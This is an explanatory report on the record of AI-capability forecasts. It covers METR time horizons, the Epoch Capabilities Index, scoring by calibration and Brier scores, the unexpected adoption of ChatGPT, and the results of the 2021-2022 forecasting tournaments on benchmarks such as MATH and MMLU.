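# Why forecasts of AI capabilities keep missing

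## What is being forecast, and how is a miss measured?

*Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that by 2028 language models would solve about half of the problems that take a person seven minutes, without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about 15 to 40 minutes on the same measure before the end of 2026.

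A forecast of AI capabilities is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or of what will follow once they can do it. Most recent forecasts concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies, governments and researchers plan around these forecasts, and many have missed. Test scores have mostly risen faster than forecasters expected, while many promised uses have come late or not at all.

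### Four things that people forecast

Some of the disagreement about this record comes from treating different kinds of forecast as if they were the same. Forecasts of benchmark scores have the clearest record. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. Forecasters predict the percentage score that models will reach by a given date, as entrants in a 2021 contest did for the benchmarks MATH and MMLU. These forecasts are easy to check, but benchmarks eventually become saturated, meaning that the top models all score close to the maximum and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

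Success on real work is harder to measure, because nobody fixes the tasks in advance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents (language models that use software tools over many steps) completed research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Rates differed widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

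Forecasts of adoption and revenue concern how many people use AI and what they pay for it. Both can grow while AI is still unreliable at real work, because a tool that often fails is worth having if its successes save hours and its failures are easy to spot. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, though the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

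Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive cannot yet be scored like benchmark forecasts, and people disagree about what would count as human-level AI. People also confuse these forecasts with forecasts of other things. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extended a trend in software tests and concluded that, if the results carried over to real software work, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Many readers took this to mean that AI would replace most workers in five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that METR had tested only tidy technical and reasoning tasks.

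In 2026, a forecast that extended the benchmark trend would have been too low for the benchmarks themselves and too high if treated as a forecast of real work. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored higher on a broad index of benchmarks than the earlier trend for such models would have predicted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay published the same month on Ramez Naam's site, compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with data on work inside AI companies. The estimates were 33 times the figure from OpenAI's own work and 41 times the figure from Google's. Some of that gap comes from measuring task length by the speed of different people, since a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as the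 generally skilled people whom METR times. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves the estimates three or four times too high.

### How developers build a language model

The way developers train these models helps explain the split. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text piece by piece, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its internal numbers. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts problems, a program or another grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ways of working more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 of December 2024, to work through a problem at length before answering. This method is easiest to apply where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue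 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Most benchmarks consist of checkable problems, unlike much paid work.

### Medians, intervals and scores

A careful forecast assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes, and the headline number is only a summary of them. A group's median forecast is the value that half of the forecasts lie above and half below. One person's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. A 90% interval is a range that should contain the outcome nine times in ten, usually with a 5% chance that the outcome lands above it and a 5% chance that it lands below. Resolution means settling the question once the outcome is known, using a rule that the organisers wrote down beforehand.

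The wording of that rule can determine who was right. METR first estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 138 minutes. After revising its set of tasks, METR raised its estimate for the same model to 214 minutes. A forecast of 200 minutes would have been far from the first estimate but close to the second.

Suppose a forecaster's median for next year's best score on a benchmark is 30%, with a 90% interval from 20% to 45%. A more cautious colleague has the same median but an interval from 5% to 75%. If the best score turns out to be 60%, both medians miss by 30 points, but the confident forecast fails worse. If the upper half of each forecast follows a bell curve, the top of the 90% interval is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so one standard deviation is about 9 points for the confident forecaster and 27 for the cautious one. The confident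 forecaster then gave a score of 60% or more a chance of about 1 in 2,000, while the cautious one gave it about 1 in 7.

The exact odds depend on the shape of the distribution (some forecasters use log-odds, a scale that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%), but the comparison does not. A forecast can also fail badly while missing by only four points, as when it gives 88% with an interval from 87% to 89% and the outcome is 92%.

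One outcome outside a 90% interval proves little, because that should happen one time in ten. Over a longer record, forecasts can be judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If six outcomes in ten fall outside a forecaster's 90% intervals, and the questions are reasonably independent, the intervals are too narrow. A useful forecast must also be narrow enough to be informative, since an interval of 0% to 100% contains every possible percentage and so gives no information about which is likely.

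For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The confident forecaster's bell curve implies a probability of about 1% that the benchmark score will pass 50%. It does pass 50%, so the forecaster's Brier score is (0.01 − 1)² = 0.98. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Had the benchmark score stayed below 50%, the confident forecaster would have scored 0.0001. Because a single outcome can change the result this much, Brier scores are most informative when averaged over many questions. The squaring also gives forecasters no reason to overstate or understate a probability, because if the true chance is q, the expected score q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² is lowest when p equals q.

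### The time horizon

Benchmarks saturate within a few years, so tracking a longer trend requires a scale that remains useful after they do. One such scale is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and has them attempt the tasks against the clock. For most tasks the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that gives the model's chance of success p on a task that takes a person t minutes:

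p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

The numbers a and b differ from model to model. The chance is 50% when b ln t equals a, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is e^((a − 1.39)/b), which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon does not have even odds on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

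On METR's chart from the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Estimates of the 50% horizon have become much less certain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed to the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to tell how far its abilities went. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its 228-task suite, and relied on estimates for the others.

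Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived, that the human sample is small and biased, and that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. METR largely concedes the point about tasks, acknowledging that they are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and that the people it times lack an employee's background knowledge. These limitations restrict what the horizon can show about jobs, but they matter less when comparing models that attempted the same tasks.

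Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend the trend line can't assume that a steady doubling time means steady progress, and a burst of doublings may partly reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises.

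METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite, as Newsroom America reported. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves the saturation problem by a different route. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, Epoch AI explains, and it borrows its method, item response theory, from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In simplified form:

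expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch uses models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one to put both benchmarks on the same scale. It can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

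The index's scale is arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a record at the time. An index score doesn't translate directly into hours or money, although Epoch AI publishes curves that convert it into expected results on particular benchmarks. A single score also hides differences between fields. In Jaeho Lee's comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 but scored 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

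### Why ten misses may be one error

Under the ECI formula, a long list of misses can also come from a single error. In an invented example, three benchmarks have difficulties of 150, 160 and 170 and the same slope, 0.1. A forecaster expects next year's best model to have a capability of 155 and so predicts scores of 62%, 38% and 18%. The model turns out to have a capability of 165 and scores 82%, 62% and 38%, so one wrong guess about capability produces three misses of 20 points or more.

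Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found that the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks had all sped up when reasoning models arrived. In the best fit, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A forecaster who extended the older, slower trend would have guessed too low on the other three measures, for much the same reason.

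A bad record proves less when the forecaster's errors are correlated. If ten outcomes each had a 5% chance of landing above a forecaster's interval and were independent, the chance of all ten doing so would be about one in ten trillion. If a single cause drove them all, the chance would be close to 5%. For cases in between, statisticians use an effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between the errors. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is about 1.2. Ten benchmark questions from one contest, all settled in the same year, may therefore provide little more evidence about a forecaster's judgement than one or two independent questions.

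## Why did ChatGPT's reception surprise the people who built it?

OpenAI's staff knew ChatGPT's abilities better than anyone when they released it on 30 November 2022, but they still badly underestimated how many people would use it. Adoption depends on much more than how well a model scores on tests.

### The launch

OpenAI's researchers began building the chatbot in early 2022, partly to improve the language models they already had. GPT-3, released in 2020, often failed to produce what a user wanted, and the researchers hoped that conversations would supply constant feedback for training. Early testers were unenthusiastic. They did not know what to talk to the chatbot about, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023).

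OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right training data. That autumn, chief executive Sam Altman and his colleagues decided to shelve the general chatbot, according to a Forbes article that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody on the staff had thought the chatbot was really useful. Altman and his colleagues reversed the decision in November, after the expert chatbots failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI products.

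Some of the team still wanted to wait. GPT-4, a much stronger model, had finished training in August, and Meta had just withdrawn its bot, Galactica, which had generated false research. Altman and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued for an early release. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) credits Schulman with casting the deciding vote about two weeks before the launch.

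OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a short Twitter thread in which Altman described it as an early demo with many limitations. The team called it a "low-key research preview". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that he also wanted to test OpenAI's servers with real users before GPT-4 arrived the following March.

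### What the staff predicted

Some employees ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. The Verge describes a Slack poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, colleagues called this wildly optimistic. These may be two memories of the same poll. The evening before the launch, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times article that the blog New Savanna (2023) excerpts.

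ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. The highest bet inside OpenAI had been 100,000, according to The Atlantic, and The Verge reported that the usual guess was between 10,000 and 50,000. Users in Japan crashed the servers within hours, and the login system became a bottleneck. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, told The Verge that he would certainly not have released it just before the winter holidays if he had known how popular it would be.

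For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the builders a few months after the launch. Schulman, who had been more hopeful than most, told him that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but nothing like mainstream popularity. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the attention it received. That estimate would have been among the highest in the betting pool, but he gave it after he knew the outcome.

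The staff had heard about the same disappointing trials, so their low guesses are closer to one shared error than to many separate ones.

OpenAI's forecasts stayed too low for a while after the launch. Kahn describes documents in which the company forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. By December 2024, The Verge was calling ChatGPT a $4 billion revenue engine. If that is a yearly figure, the 2024 forecast was too low by a factor of up to four.

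### A new product from an old model

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had spent most of a year selling software developers access to models of similar ability through an API, which let them build the models into their own programs. ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5 and a close relative of InstructGPT, which the company had released in January 2022. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, told Heaven that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models. Schulman agreed that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference.

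ChatGPT's builders had measured the model's ability roughly correctly but misjudged the demand for it. A forecaster who knew all its benchmark scores in advance would have had no warning of how the public would receive it.

Brockman likewise told Stratechery that his "prediction error" was failing to see that people would love GPT-3.5. He expected GPT-4 to change the world, and in 2023 he wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with that model (Teo, *ChatGPT just turned one*). So he was right that a language model would win a mass audience, but he thought it would have to be much better first.

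### Why so many people wanted it

Anyone could sign up for ChatGPT for free, while earlier models had reached the public only through other companies' software. This must have mattered, since few of the students who used ChatGPT for homework in its first 24 hours would have paid for a developer account and written code to reach GPT-3.5. But price can't be the whole explanation, since Brockman recalls that OpenAI had to pay its roughly 200 testers to use the chatbot before its release.

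The chat format made the model much easier to use. Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 had no graphical interface until OpenAI gave it one made for a demonstration to Bill Gates. Schulman told Heaven that users could now get what they wanted by going back and forth with the model. But chatbots were not new. OpenAI had shown one at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. Google had built Meena and LaMDA, though people used them more for fun than for practical tasks, according to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-written summary of an interview with Schulman.

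Heaven himself favours training on human feedback as the explanation. OpenAI asked a large group of people which of the model's responses to a prompt they preferred, and used their choices to guide reinforcement learning. The raters rewarded helpful and truthful answers, and ChatGPT also learned to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear and to refuse some requests.

InstructGPT is a problem for this explanation, because OpenAI had trained it in nearly the same way and it drew far less attention. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the team had added conversational data and adjusted the training, and that the new data helped a great deal. Human feedback may therefore have mattered most when combined with dialogue. The feedback taught the model to act on ordinary requests, and the chat window let people make those requests without learning to write prompts.

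OpenAI changed the price, format and training data together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to ChatGPT's popularity. Leike said in 2023 that he didn't understand what was driving its spread. Imitation was probably one cause. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers, each advertising a free product that readers could try within minutes.

### Why the builders didn't see it coming

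Some of OpenAI's own staff have tried to explain why they guessed so low. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven that people who work with the models all day forget how surprising they are to outsiders. Brockman said that whenever OpenAI has a new model, the staff see only flaws in the previous one, and by November 2022 they had been using GPT-4 for months. Fedus recalled that ChatGPT couldn't even do arithmetic.

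Familiarity is a good explanation for the staff's low opinion of the model, but not for the testers' lukewarm response, since they had no GPT-4 to compare it with. The test results were mixed. The team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Fedus remembers that roughly 10% of them used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Fedus and Schulman both told Heaven the trials had been encouraging, but Brockman remembers that the product looked like a failure unless one examined the details.

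Even someone who studied those trials carefully would have learned little about the first week. Ten per cent of 50 people is only five. More importantly, OpenAI had invited every tester personally, so the trials could show how many people kept using ChatGPT but not how many strangers would hear of it and want to try it, which the betting pool depended on almost entirely.

The record of earlier chatbots also pointed to a low guess. Fedus told Heaven that so many general-purpose chatbots had failed that he knew the odds were against this one. A median of 50,000 users was defensible on that record. Treating a million as absurd was the worse mistake, because free internet products sometimes spread very fast, and a sensible 90% interval would have allowed for that. The staff made single guesses, so nobody can check their intervals, but the reaction to the person who suggested a million indicates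 that most of them would have made their intervals far too narrow.

### Rivals and the view that ChatGPT was nothing new

Google reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of the launch. It released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Microsoft committed up to $10 billion more to OpenAI in January and added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Amazon had a chatbot called Q by the end of the year.

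The New York Times, in an article excerpted on New Savanna, reported from interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers that the large technology companies already had similar systems in development. Fear of chatbots misbehaving, and of legal and economic trouble, had slowed them down, but these fears influenced them less once ChatGPT had succeeded. In AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, Sarah Myers West called the competition that followed a race to the bottom. The article itself says only that ChatGPT "probably" pushed others to release products.

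The rivals' quick response supports a view common among the builders, that ChatGPT was scientifically unremarkable. Fedus said the team had avoided presenting it as a fundamental advance. The underlying model was months old, OpenAI had already used the training method, and the benchmark scores had hardly moved. ChatGPT also made things up. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that systems like it were "impressive but not robust", because their weaknesses show after a hundred uses.

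Leike partly disagreed. He thought that a model that talks in dialogue, is easy to access and tries to be helpful was "amazing progress", even though its basic abilities were the same. He had a fair point, because making an existing ability usable is an achievement that benchmarks barely measure. But the sceptical view was accurate about the science, and it misled people only when they used it to predict the public's reaction.

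### A billion users, seven months late

Three years later OpenAI made the opposite error. It wanted ChatGPT to have one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but the chatbot was still approaching that number in late July 2026, according to The Information. On 31 July OpenAI announced more than one billion active users across all its products, including the programming tool Codex (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users in August.

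The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) called the missed goal the first real sign that even the leader in consumer AI was falling short of its own forecasts. But the miss was much smaller than the one in 2022. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and just over 900 million in February 2026, so it was probably 10% to 20% short of a billion at the end of 2025. A company target is also partly meant to motivate staff, so missing one is weaker evidence of poor judgement than losing a bet.

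The table uses OpenAI's announced user numbers, as collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The growth rates are simple averages.

| Period | Weekly users at start and end | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| February to July 2025 | 400 million to 700 million | 60 million |
| July to October 2025 | 700 million to 800 million | 33 million |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 million to 900 million | 25 million |
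| February to August 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | 17 million |

At its early 2025 growth rate, ChatGPT would have reached a billion weekly users that December, which was OpenAI's target. OpenAI may have set the target simply by assuming that rate would continue. Growth then slowed. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), citing The Information, attributes the slowdown to users' bad reaction to GPT-5 and to increased competition. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users by July 2026. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that OpenAI was also struggling with cancelled subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026).

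ChatGPT won its first million users with a model hardly more capable than its predecessors. GPT-5 was a more capable model, but its release annoyed many users. Brockman told Stratechery that people who use chat mainly instead of a search engine may get little direct benefit from a more intelligent model.

A forecast that extended the slow growth of early 2026 would soon have been wrong too. At that rate, ChatGPT would have had about 1.03 billion weekly users by late September, but OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said ChatGPT had gained roughly 100 million users in each of two consecutive 30-day periods, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI still put the total at more than 1.2 billion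 on 2 December, so either growth had slowed again or the company had not updated its figure.

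## How far off were the forecasting tournaments of 2021 and 2022?

Forecasting tournaments allow a stricter test than OpenAI's betting pool did, because entrants state probabilities instead of single guesses. Three have produced results on AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest in 2021 to forecast AI performance on four benchmarks, and added his own forecasts a year later. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) made forecasts about threats to humanity and answered some questions about AI progress. The AI Progress Tournament ran for several years on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts.

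Two benchmarks matter most below, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from American high-school mathematics contests, and the model has to write its own answers. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from school to professional level. Guessing earns about 25%, and experts answering questions in their own subjects would score about 90%.

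| Exercise | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 60 to 70 entrants | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 60 to 70 entrants | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 60 to 70 entrants | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 60 to 70 entrants | Robust image recognition, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
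| Follow-up, July 2022 | Steinhardt and his research group | MATH, June 2023 | 73% | 69.6% |
| Follow-up, July 2022 | Steinhardt and his research group | MMLU, June 2023 | 82% | 86.4% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | MATH | 9.3% and 21.4% likely | Higher than most expected |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | MMLU | 7.2% and 25% likely | Higher than most expected |
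| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% and 43.5% likely | Higher than most expected |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% and 8.6% likely | Gold in July 2025 |
| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | 25 to 100 per question | Benchmark scores | One per question | Higher than forecast overall |
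| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | 25 to 100 per question | Computing hardware and numbers of papers | One per question | Lower than forecast overall |

For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the table gives the probability that superforecasters and experts, in that order, assigned to what happened.

### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's research group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. In the summer of 2021, entrants gave probability distributions for the best score any model would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, they forecast scores on a video recognition benchmark and a test of how accurately image-recognition models classify pictures altered to fool them.

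The worst miss was on MATH. The best model scored 6.9% when the contest began, and the entrants' central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. According to Planned Obsolescence, they thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva then scored 50.3%. The entrants had not expected the record to reach 52% until June 2025, so Minerva was almost three years early. The MMLU record beat their forecast by about ten points, and both results fell outside the 90% intervals. The other two results fell within the intervals, with models doing slightly better than expected on video and slightly worse on altered images.

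Google published Minerva's score on the day the question closed, which Steinhardt understood to be a coincidence. If Google had waited until 1 July, the record would still have been about 7%, and the contest's best-known failure, the 12.7% forecast, would have been a modest overestimate instead of an underestimate. Even then, the entrants' forecast for June 2023 would have been far too low, at 21% against a record of 69.6%.

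The forecasters may have been so far off because they were not trying very hard. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over four years, or roughly $80 per entrant. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. One experienced entrant later estimated a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result. For MATH, he was about 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

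Steinhardt had another check on this explanation. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record and an interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Their software didn't limit how wide the forecast could be. Minerva's score was still around the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher. Low pay and awkward software may have made the MMLU miss worse, but they can't account for the miss on MATH.

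It is less clear whether AI researchers would have done better. In 2021 Steinhardt was surprised by how much progress the entrants predicted, and doubted that his own range for MATH in 2025 would have reached 50%. He believed that most of his colleagues expected even less. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the experiment showed that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. The evidence from the first year does not fully support that claim, because Steinhardt had only conversations with other researchers, not advance forecasts, and the contest appears to have been open to anyone who signed up.

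### Steinhardt's own forecasts a year later

After the results came in, Steinhardt urged other researchers to record numerical forecasts and did so himself. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a one-hour meeting at which his research group listed considerations, looked up data, made forecasts, and then discussed and revised them.

The group used several methods to forecast the record score on MATH. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and continuing at that rate from 50.3% would bring it to 85% by June 2023. But on other benchmarks, gains had usually slowed after a sudden jump. Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.

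He also listed ways to improve on Minerva, which produced many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer. A better way of choosing might add 8 points or more, training on more mathematical text about 5, and a better-trained underlying model about 4. He estimated a median gain of 21 points if a large company tried to raise the score, which again led to 71%, but he also gave a 12% chance of no significant progress. He then moved his forecast slightly towards the Metaculus crowd's 74%, ending with a median of 73% and an 80% interval from 55% to 90%.

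Steinhardt began his MMLU forecast by estimating what a model with the combined strengths of two existing models would score, which forecasters on Hypermind seem to have overlooked. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record with 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model with the strengths of both would score 67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9)/3, or 74.2%. At the time, Hypermind's median forecast for the following June was 72.5%, below that combined score even though it allowed for another year of research. Steinhardt's median was 82%.

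In June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, and the record on MMLU was 86.4%, set by GPT-4. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, both near the middle. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, with a July median of 64.1%, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

Steinhardt then checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but he forgot that developers would train larger models on more data. He also forgot that a new record-setting model might lack an advantage the previous one had. OpenAI's model set the record with much less specialised mathematical training than Google had given Minerva. OpenAI's researchers also had a result about ten points higher, but it didn't count because they had trained on data that the rules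 excluded. If it had counted, the score would have been close to 80%, still inside Steinhardt's 80% interval.

These forecasts were good, but the task was easier than the one entrants had faced in 2021, because the forecasts covered one year and the jump that had surprised everyone had just happened. Steinhardt also judged any ambiguous cases on MATH, an arrangement he called "perhaps a bit sketchy".

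*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. The finding about researchers is based on Steinhardt's two forecasts and his provisional assessment, in 2023, of the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. None of the tournament's benchmark questions had come due by then, so he assessed the experts partly by comparing their forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

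### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. The 80 experts came from several fields, including AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute rewarded them both for their own accuracy and for reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

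By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters had assigned the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

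For a test score, such a figure is presumably the chance of a result at least as high as the real one. If so, neither group did as badly on the benchmarks as the Hypermind entrants had. The experts' figures of 21% to 44% mean that the results were on the high side of what they expected, but not astonishingly high. Even the superforecasters' 7.2% for MMLU puts the outcome just inside a 90% interval.

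The superforecasters would have done much worse on MATH if they had kept their first-stage forecasts. Their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was then only 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50% in the summer of 2022. Steinhardt thought the forecasts were so low because the superforecasters had missed Minerva. They raised their forecasts in later stages, and at least one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress.

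Both groups clearly failed to predict AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Experts had given it 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. In 2025 every model failed on the sixth problem, usually the hardest. A year later several AI systems had perfect scores, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

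The experts gave all four AI outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did, and so their forecasts were more accurate. Some of that advantage may reflect optimism about technology rather than knowledge of the field, because experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters on climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

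Across all the resolved questions, the two kinds of forecaster were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

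Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The choice of questions favored these rules, since many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend-extending rule.

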